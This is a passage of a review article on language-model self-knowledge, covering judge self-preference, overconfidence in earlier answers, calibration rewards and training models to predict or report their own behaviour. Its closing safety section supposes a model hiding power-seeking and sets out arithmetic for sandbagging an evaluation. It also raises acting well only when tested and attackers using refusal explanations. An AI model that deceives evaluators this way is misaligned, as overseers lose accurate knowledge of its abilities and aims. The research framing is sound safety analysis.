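A small bias can still matter when models have similar scores. Pombal and colleagues also tested judges on medical conversations, where they had no program to check the verdicts and used the majority vote of five models instead. Compared with that vote, GPT-5 overrated its own performance by about 4 points. Combining the verdicts of several judges reduced self-preference on the simple instructions but didn't remove it.

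### Removing the preference

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove self-preference by changing a judge model's activations. Llama 3.1 8B compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three models from other families voted on which was better. The researchers calculated the average difference between the judge's activations when it chose fairly and when it wrongly chose its own summary, then added this difference to its activations while it judged.

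In one version, this reversed 97% of the judge's unjustified votes for itself. But it also reversed 87% of its justified votes for itself and 23% of its correct votes for GPT-3.5. At these rates, the number of correct votes on the 100 questions in the table would fall from 74 to about 42. The pattern seems mainly to have made the model vote against itself, whether or not its summary was better.

Preference tuning on examples of all three kinds of vote was more selective. It reversed only 49% of the judge's unjustified votes, but also only 11% of its justified votes for itself and 8% of its correct votes for GPT-3.5. At those rates, the model in the table would get about 76 votes right. Reminding the judge about self-preference corrected none of its unjustified votes.

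### Being told whose work it is

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated a model's recognition of its own work from being told that the work is its own. They gave ten recent models the same list of 200 ready-made story elements, such as events and characters, and had each model repeatedly choose 20 for a story. Since the models wrote nothing, they couldn't be identified by prose style. But each model's choices were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

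The models then rated all the selections on a scale from 1 to 7 without being told who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average ratings. This was mostly because some models made better selections, which other judges also rated highly, and some judges gave higher ratings to everyone. After controlling for both, and leaving out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the average advantage for a model's own selections was 0.003 points.

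Chae and colleagues then labelled selections as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely.

| | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Really the judge's own | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Really another model's | 4.91 | 4.48 |

All ten judges gave higher ratings to work labelled as their own. The label made a difference of about 0.4 points, while the work's actual source made almost none. A model's belief about what it has made can therefore affect its judgement even if it cannot recognize its own work.

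Labels don't always have this effect. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked medical answers, and each ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced this bias by about 8%. One possible reason is that a model's name also carries a reputation. Chae and colleagues cite an experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised the scores given by models from several companies.

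### Standing by an answer

Models also treat an answer differently when it appears to be their own earlier answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models questions with two options, such as the latitude of a city. They then gave the model advice from a fictitious second model, whose answers they chose and whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%, and let it answer again. They sometimes left the first answer visible and sometimes replaced it with "xx".

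The table shows how often Gemma 3 12B changed its answer.

| | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice, including none | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Opposing advice | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| All kinds, with the first answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

Seeing its own answer made the model much less likely to change it and raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model that the answer came from another model. The effect therefore depended on whether the model took the answer to be its own, much as Johansson's participants defended photographs they believed they had chosen.

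In an easier task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model corrected the wrong answer 74.5% of the time but changed its own answer only 8.8% of the time, so it wasn't just copying its earlier answer.

The model also reacted too strongly to criticism. If its confidence in an answer is p, and an adviser who is right with probability q disagrees, its new confidence should be

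p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q].

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should drop to about 63% and it should keep the answer. When the adviser disagreed and Gemma's first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.6 times as much as it should have. If the 80% confident model overreacted this much, its confidence would drop to about 37% and it would switch answers. When the adviser agreed, Gemma's confidence rose only about 1.1 times as much as it should have.

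When Gemma's first answer was hidden and an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed with it, the model usually switched if its confidence had been below 77%. On a question with two options, such advice is no better than a coin toss, so it should make no difference.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential. But a general tendency to please should also make a model overreact to agreement, which hardly happened. Nor does such a tendency explain why a model is more likely to keep an answer it can see. Kumaran and colleagues think there are two separate mechanisms, one that favours consistency and another that gives too much weight to contradiction. Three other models, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview, were also more likely to keep an answer they could see.

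*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar effect in six open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it reduced the overconfidence and required no training.

A model's stated confidence may partly reflect how committed it is to an answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that the probabilities a model assigns to its answers track the evidence, while the confidence it states in words tracks its readiness to commit. A user who asks "Are you sure?" may therefore learn more about whether the model will stick to its answer than whether the answer is right.

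### Explaining a failure

In 1972 Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed the actor-observer asymmetry, the idea that people explain their own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by character. For example, a man who arrives late blames the traffic but thinks a late colleague is disorganized. Bertram Malle's 2006 review of the research found little sign of the asymmetry overall, although it appeared when people explained bad events.

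Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, looked for the same pattern in six language models. They used GPT-5.1 to write 200 records of AI agent failures with deliberately unclear causes. In one, an agent asked to "clean up" some code deletes an old function that the user may have wanted to keep. The request was vague, but the agent could have asked the user to clarify it.

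Each model read every record twice, once presented as its own work and once as another agent's work that it was reviewing. Each time, it had to blame either the agent or outside factors for the failure. Depending on the model and the type of record, it blamed outside factors for "its own" failure but the agent for "another's" in 5% to 31% of cases, and did the reverse in 1% to 10%. If the models had only been inconsistent, the two patterns should have been about equally common, so the way the work was presented probably affected their explanations.

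It is less clear that the models were excusing themselves. The second prompt changed both the model's job and whose work it was, and a reviewer is expected to find fault. Asking a model to review its own work would help to separate these effects. The models also hadn't produced any of these failures. Li and colleagues ran further tests with failures whose causes they knew, but those prompts described a defensive worker or a critical observer, so they were close to instructions to show the bias.

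A more natural test is to ask agents about a task they took part in. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), people and agents based on Llama-3.3-70B made decisions in pairs, then rated their own share of the credit or blame for the results. The agents were less inclined than people to claim more credit for good results than blame for bad ones. They also used a narrower range of the rating scale, which may explain part of the difference.

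## Can training give a model better self-knowledge?

Training can make a model's statements about itself more accurate, and the clearest gains are in calibration. It can also improve a model's reports of how it makes choices and what happens inside it. There is less evidence that trained models know more about themselves than an outside observer could learn, or that they make better decisions as a result.

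Training a model to know itself better requires correct answers about that model. Researchers can get them by marking the model's work, running the model on the same prompt many times or reading its internal numbers.

### Rewarding honest confidence

When developers train models to reason, they usually give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly then earns 0.1 on average by guessing and nothing by admitting that it doesn't know, so it learns to guess. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q after each answer and changed the reward to

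c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term, known as the Brier score, is a penalty for being confidently wrong or needlessly doubtful.

Under this reward, a model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is p, its average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The slope of this expression with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the reward rises until q reaches p and falls after that. A model that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49 on average if it gives a confidence of 70%, 0.45 if it gives 50% and 0.40 if it gives 100%.

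Under the Brier penalty, a model can avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, but its reward is then zero. If it instead gives an answer with probability p of being right and states p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is above zero and rises with p. Some other penalties that encourage honest confidence lack this advantage. For example, a logarithmic penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. An honest model with a 50% chance of being right then has an expected reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5 ≈ −0.19, so a deliberately wrong answer would score higher. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it can never exceed 1.

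Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The table shows the AUROC and calibration error for the training task and six other sets of questions. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten groups by confidence.

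| Training | Calibration error, same task | AUROC, same task | Calibration error, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model judging its answers | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and honest confidence | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task, and accuracy was only slightly lower than with the ordinary reward (62.1% compared with 63.0%). The model also got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, feedback from past contracts mostly just lowered models' confidence.

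The model may not have learned much specific to itself. The second model, which learned to judge the first one's answers from the outside, did almost as well on the training task. Anyone who reads the paragraphs can notice that one is missing. The second model did worse than the first on other tasks, which could mean that the first had learned to use information about its own reasoning. But the two models also trained differently, which Damani and colleagues suggest may explain the difference.

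Better confidence estimates can improve decisions. If a model answers the same question several times, it can give more weight to the answers it is more confident in. For example, one answer given with 90% confidence would outweigh two matching answers given with 30% confidence each. Damani and colleagues report that weighting answers by confidence improved accuracy.

### Choosing a strategy or a tool

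An agent can also use an estimate of its competence to choose what to do. *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (Valiente and Pilly, 2024) adds such an estimate to Dreamer-v3, a program that learns a world model and uses it to imagine the results of its actions. The added component learns from the agent's past successes and failures to predict whether it will complete its task within one fifth of the available time, two fifths, and so on.

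At each step, the agent looks for a plan that raises its predicted chance of success. If s is the world model's internal state and ψᵢ(s) is the predicted chance of finishing by the i-th deadline, the agent repeatedly changes the state to

s + β∇ₛ Σᵢ ψᵢ(s),

where ∇ₛ gives the direction in which the total rises fastest and β sets the size of the change. It then acts as it normally would in the altered state. If it expects to fail, this pushes it away from its usual behaviour and towards something more promising.

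Valiente and Pilly tested this in a simulator for robot arms and, with a version built on a language model, in a simulated household. They report that their agents solved unfamiliar tasks more effectively than Dreamer-v3 or agents that relied on prompts alone. Some of the benefit may come from the extra search rather than from accurate self-knowledge. Running the same search with shuffled competence estimates would help separate the two effects.

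Choosing the plan with the highest estimated chance of success also tends to select plans that the agent overrates. Suppose ten plans each have a 50% chance of success, and each estimate is equally likely to be 20 points too high or too low. At least one estimate will almost certainly be too high, so the agent will choose a plan it rates at 70% and succeed half the time. This problem is worse in unfamiliar situations, where the agent's estimates are less reliable.

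Some agents need to decide whether to answer from memory or use a tool such as search. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, each search takes away 0.1 points, and the agent is right 95% of the time after searching. It should search only if its chance of being right from memory is below 85%. The agent will search too often if it underestimates that chance and too rarely if it overestimates it.

*SMART* (2025) addresses the first mistake by training agents on more than 3,000 questions in three domains. Each question comes with a worked solution that shows which steps a model can do from its own knowledge and which need a tool. The questions contrast areas where models do well with areas where they struggle, so an agent could learn what is hard for language models in general without learning its own limits.

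### Reporting the reasons for a choice

Training can also improve a model's account of how it chooses. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Interpretability* with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They had first taught each model the preferences of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, from 50 choices per character. Each character's preferences were random weights on five features, such as ceiling height.

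The researchers used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights the models were actually using. At first, the weights the models reported correlated with these estimates at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The weights reported by versions that hadn't learned the characters' choices barely correlated with the same estimates (0.10 and −0.01).

Next, the researchers gave the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation anyone has found in people is about 0.80.

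The models also improved at describing choices they had not been trained to make. For 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The models had to rely on their own ideas about the characters, such as what Jean Valjean looks for in a cereal, so these weights were not random. Another model might have similar ideas, so it would be useful to test how well it could guess the weights.

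Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect, since learning the choices may simply have disposed them to describe those choices correctly. The experiment also measured only whether the reports improved. If a report showed that the model gave too much weight to ceiling height, a user could correct the model, but the training gave it no incentive to choose better by itself.

### Nine questions about a model's behaviour

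*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested a wider range of self-knowledge by asking models nine kinds of question about how they would respond to problems in mathematics, programming, safety and social bias.

| What the model has to give | Form of answer |
|---|---|
| Whether an edit to the prompt would change its answer | Yes or no |
| How likely an edit is to change its answer | Probability |
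| Which of three edits is most likely to change its answer | Choice |
| Which of three parts of the prompt affects its answer most | Choice |
| How likely it is to answer correctly | Probability |
| How confident it said it was when it answered earlier | Probability |
| How often its output would have a certain feature, such as a particular keyword | Probability |
| The full output it would produce | Text |
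| An edit that would change its answer | Text |

The correct answers came from the model's own behaviour. For example, the researchers tested whether an edit changed a model's answer by running the original and edited prompts several times each and comparing the most common answers.

In one arithmetic problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so Alex weighs 498 pounds and together they weigh 623. The edit added a misleading remark that Alex's recorded weight was 497 pounds. GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. But when the researchers asked whether the remark would change their answers, both models answered no.

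Claude Opus 4.7 also answered no, correctly, since it gave 622 in only three of its ten runs. All three models gave almost the same reason, that they would work out Alex's weight from Grace's and ignore the remark. This describes what a careful solver would do, and it happened to be accurate only for Claude.

Claude made a similar mistake on a problem about how many hours two people would need to finish a jigsaw puzzle. The prompt included an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. Claude predicted that this instruction affected its answer most, but it ignored the instruction every time. Its answer depended instead on the request for hours. Without that request, Claude usually answered 60, the number of minutes.

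### Scoring against the base rate

A model can get a high score on these questions without knowing anything about particular cases. If edits change its answer on 5 problems out of 100, it can say "no change" every time and be right 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple predictor that knows only how often each outcome occurs:

skill = model's score − simple predictor's score.

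If a model's answers stay the same in 95% of cases and it always predicts "no change", its skill is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. If another model's answers change half the time and it correctly predicts whether they will change in 80% of cases, its skill is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, although its raw score is lower.

When changes are rare, this correction can give a model negative skill even though its predictions contain information. Suppose the model whose answers change on 5 problems spots 4 of them but also raises 10 false alarms. It is right on 89 problems, so its skill is −0.06. Yet 4 of its 14 predictions of a change are right, or 29%, which is much better than the base rate of 5%.

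Across 18 models, the best average skill was 0.147, for DeepSeek-V3.1. More capable models were not consistently better.

### What the training improved

Zeng and colleagues then trained three open models by reinforcement learning on new problems from about 100 other datasets. A second language model suggested edits that might change the first model's answer, and software tested each edit by running the model. The reward was the model's score on the question, plus a bonus of 0.5 for an answer in the required format.

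All three models improved, but the averages need some care because the simple predictor scores zero on the two questions that call for text, so the models get full credit for whatever they score on them. The third column gives the average for the other seven questions, calculated from the published scores. The last column gives the share of the raw-score improvement that came from better answers rather than better formatting.

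| Model | Skill on all nine, before → after | Skill on the other seven, before → after | Share from better answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 → 0.092 | −0.104 → 0.000 | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 → 0.120 | −0.013 → −0.002 | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 → 0.127 | −0.027 → −0.001 | 38% |

On the seven questions with a meaningful base rate for comparison, the trained models only matched the simple predictor on average. They beat it on some, such as which of three edits would most affect their answer. Much of the improvement for Llama and GPT-OSS came from giving answers that the scoring software could read. Before training, GPT-OSS sometimes reasoned for so long that it never gave an answer.

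Training on one kind of question sometimes helped with another. Llama's skill at choosing between edits rose from −0.06 to 0.15 after training on questions about which part of a prompt mattered most, but only to 0.07 after training on choosing between edits. However, training it to predict its full output made it slightly worse at predicting whether an edit would change its answer.

The researchers also trained models to predict how a judge would score their behaviour in long conversations involving tool use. This helped Llama and GPT-OSS on the nine questions but made Qwen worse. Training Llama to imitate correct examples, without reinforcement learning, lowered its average skill to −0.069, largely because it produced gibberish on kinds of question it had not been trained on.

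To test for privileged access, Zeng and colleagues asked trained models to predict each other's behaviour. Qwen was better than Llama at predicting how often edits would change Llama's answers. But Qwen and GPT-OSS each predicted their own behaviour better than the other did. Qwen scored 0.129 on its own behaviour, compared with 0.067 for GPT-OSS, and GPT-OSS scored 0.125 on its own, compared with 0.085 for Qwen.

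The comparison with Llama isn't decisive, because Llama was much weaker to begin with. The other pair doesn't establish privileged access either, since a very similar model might have predicted each one just as well. Part of what the models learned from the training seems to be how prompts affect language models in general.

### Reporting checkable internal facts

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to report facts about their own processing. In many recent models, some layers contain a large number of small networks called experts, and a "router" picks a few to process each token. Someone reading a conversation can't tell which experts processed the word "cat" in layer 17, but software can record it.

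Geiping compares the ability to report such facts to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, because the facts exist whether or not the model reports them and others can check them. The questions also covered which next words the model had given a high probability, how uncertain it had been, and at which layer its prediction had settled.

A model might learn to answer by memorizing which expert usually handles "cat". To discourage this, Geiping kept a table of the most common answer for each word and question, and gave a training example a tenth of the usual weight when the correct answer matched the table. The main model learned to answer most of the questions, but not those about how much of the work the leading expert had received. Three other models also learned to report their experts, including one with 256 experts per layer, where a random guess would be right 0.4% of the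 time.

It is less clear that the models read these facts from their internal state. The same text can go to different experts if the software rounds numbers slightly differently, which can happen when it processes several conversations together. When two experts were almost tied, the main model usually named one of them but could only guess which had been chosen, so it may have been inferring the likely experts from the text. In another test, Geiping forced the model to use different experts. Except when a random expert replaced the leading one, the fully trained models still named the new experts more often than chance, which suggests that their reports depended partly on their internal state.

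The training had little effect on the main model's general abilities, honesty or truthfulness. The model claimed human attributes, such as being able to scratch its head, less often and did slightly better on some questions about itself. It may also have become slightly more aware of being evaluated. These tests don't show that it made better decisions.

### The moving target

Training a model on facts about itself can change those facts, whereas teaching it the capital of France doesn't change the capital. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model sends "cat" to expert 12 before training and to expert 31 afterwards. If the training data still gives 12 as the correct answer, the model loses reward for accurately answering 31. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar problem in a model they had trained, whose descriptions of itself partly matched how it used to behave.

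Geiping argues that outdated answers can also teach a model the wrong method. Nothing in the model's current state corresponds to the old answer, so it can improve only by guessing from the text. He therefore recorded each correct answer during the same computation used for training. Many of the answers changed during training, and in those cases the trained models mostly reported the new ones.

Zeng and colleagues instead measured most of their correct answers once, before training. When they updated the answers as the model changed, its predictions didn't improve. The two results are compatible, because their training made only small changes to the models. A small change can easily alter which of 256 experts comes first, but is less likely to alter the answer to an arithmetic problem. Damani and colleagues avoided the difficulty by marking each answer as the model gave it.

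Training can also make a model's self-reports more accurate by making the model easier to describe. A student who predicts that she will be in bed by eleven can make the prediction true by going to bed on time. Geiping would welcome such a change inside a model, because internal decisions that a model can report may also be more reliable. But he found that the model's internal states were no easier to read with probes after training.

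Training could also change a model's behaviour in undesirable ways. For example, a model that always gave in to users would be very easy to predict. Comparing its forecasts with the base rate helps to reveal this, since a simple predictor would do equally well.

### Safety benefits and risks

Plunkett and colleagues argue that better self-reports could make AI systems much safer. A model that described its reasons accurately might reveal that it was seeking power, and users would know when to distrust its advice. They hope that training a model on self-reports researchers can check will also improve the ones that can't be checked.

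This hope depends on whether accuracy carries over to cases where a model has something to hide. A model has no reason to lie about how Macbeth chooses a flat. A model that wanted power could learn to describe such choices perfectly and still hide that desire, so better self-knowledge would not by itself make it more honest.

Zeng and colleagues point out that accurate reports can also help attackers. If a model explains exactly why it refused a harmful request, a developer can use the explanation to fix unnecessary refusals, but an attacker can use it to rewrite the request. In a preliminary experiment, models described their own weak points before another model tried to make them misbehave. The descriptions seemed to help the attacking model slightly against Llama and Qwen, and more so after training, but the effects were mostly within the margin of error.

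Better self-knowledge might also help a model evade its developers. Barkan and colleagues suggested that overconfident models would be bad at sandbagging because they would miss their target score. A model that knew it could get 50% of questions right could score 40% by deliberately answering a fifth of the questions wrong. A model that was better at recognizing tests could also behave well only when it was being tested.

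So far, the measured benefits are stronger than the measured harms, but the benefits come mainly from training for calibration. An agent that knows when it is likely to fail can ask for help or leave a task to someone else. The case for training models to explain themselves is weaker because their explanations are still often wrong. Zeng and colleagues advise users to check even a trained model's self-reports before acting on them, because an unreliable report can be worse than none.
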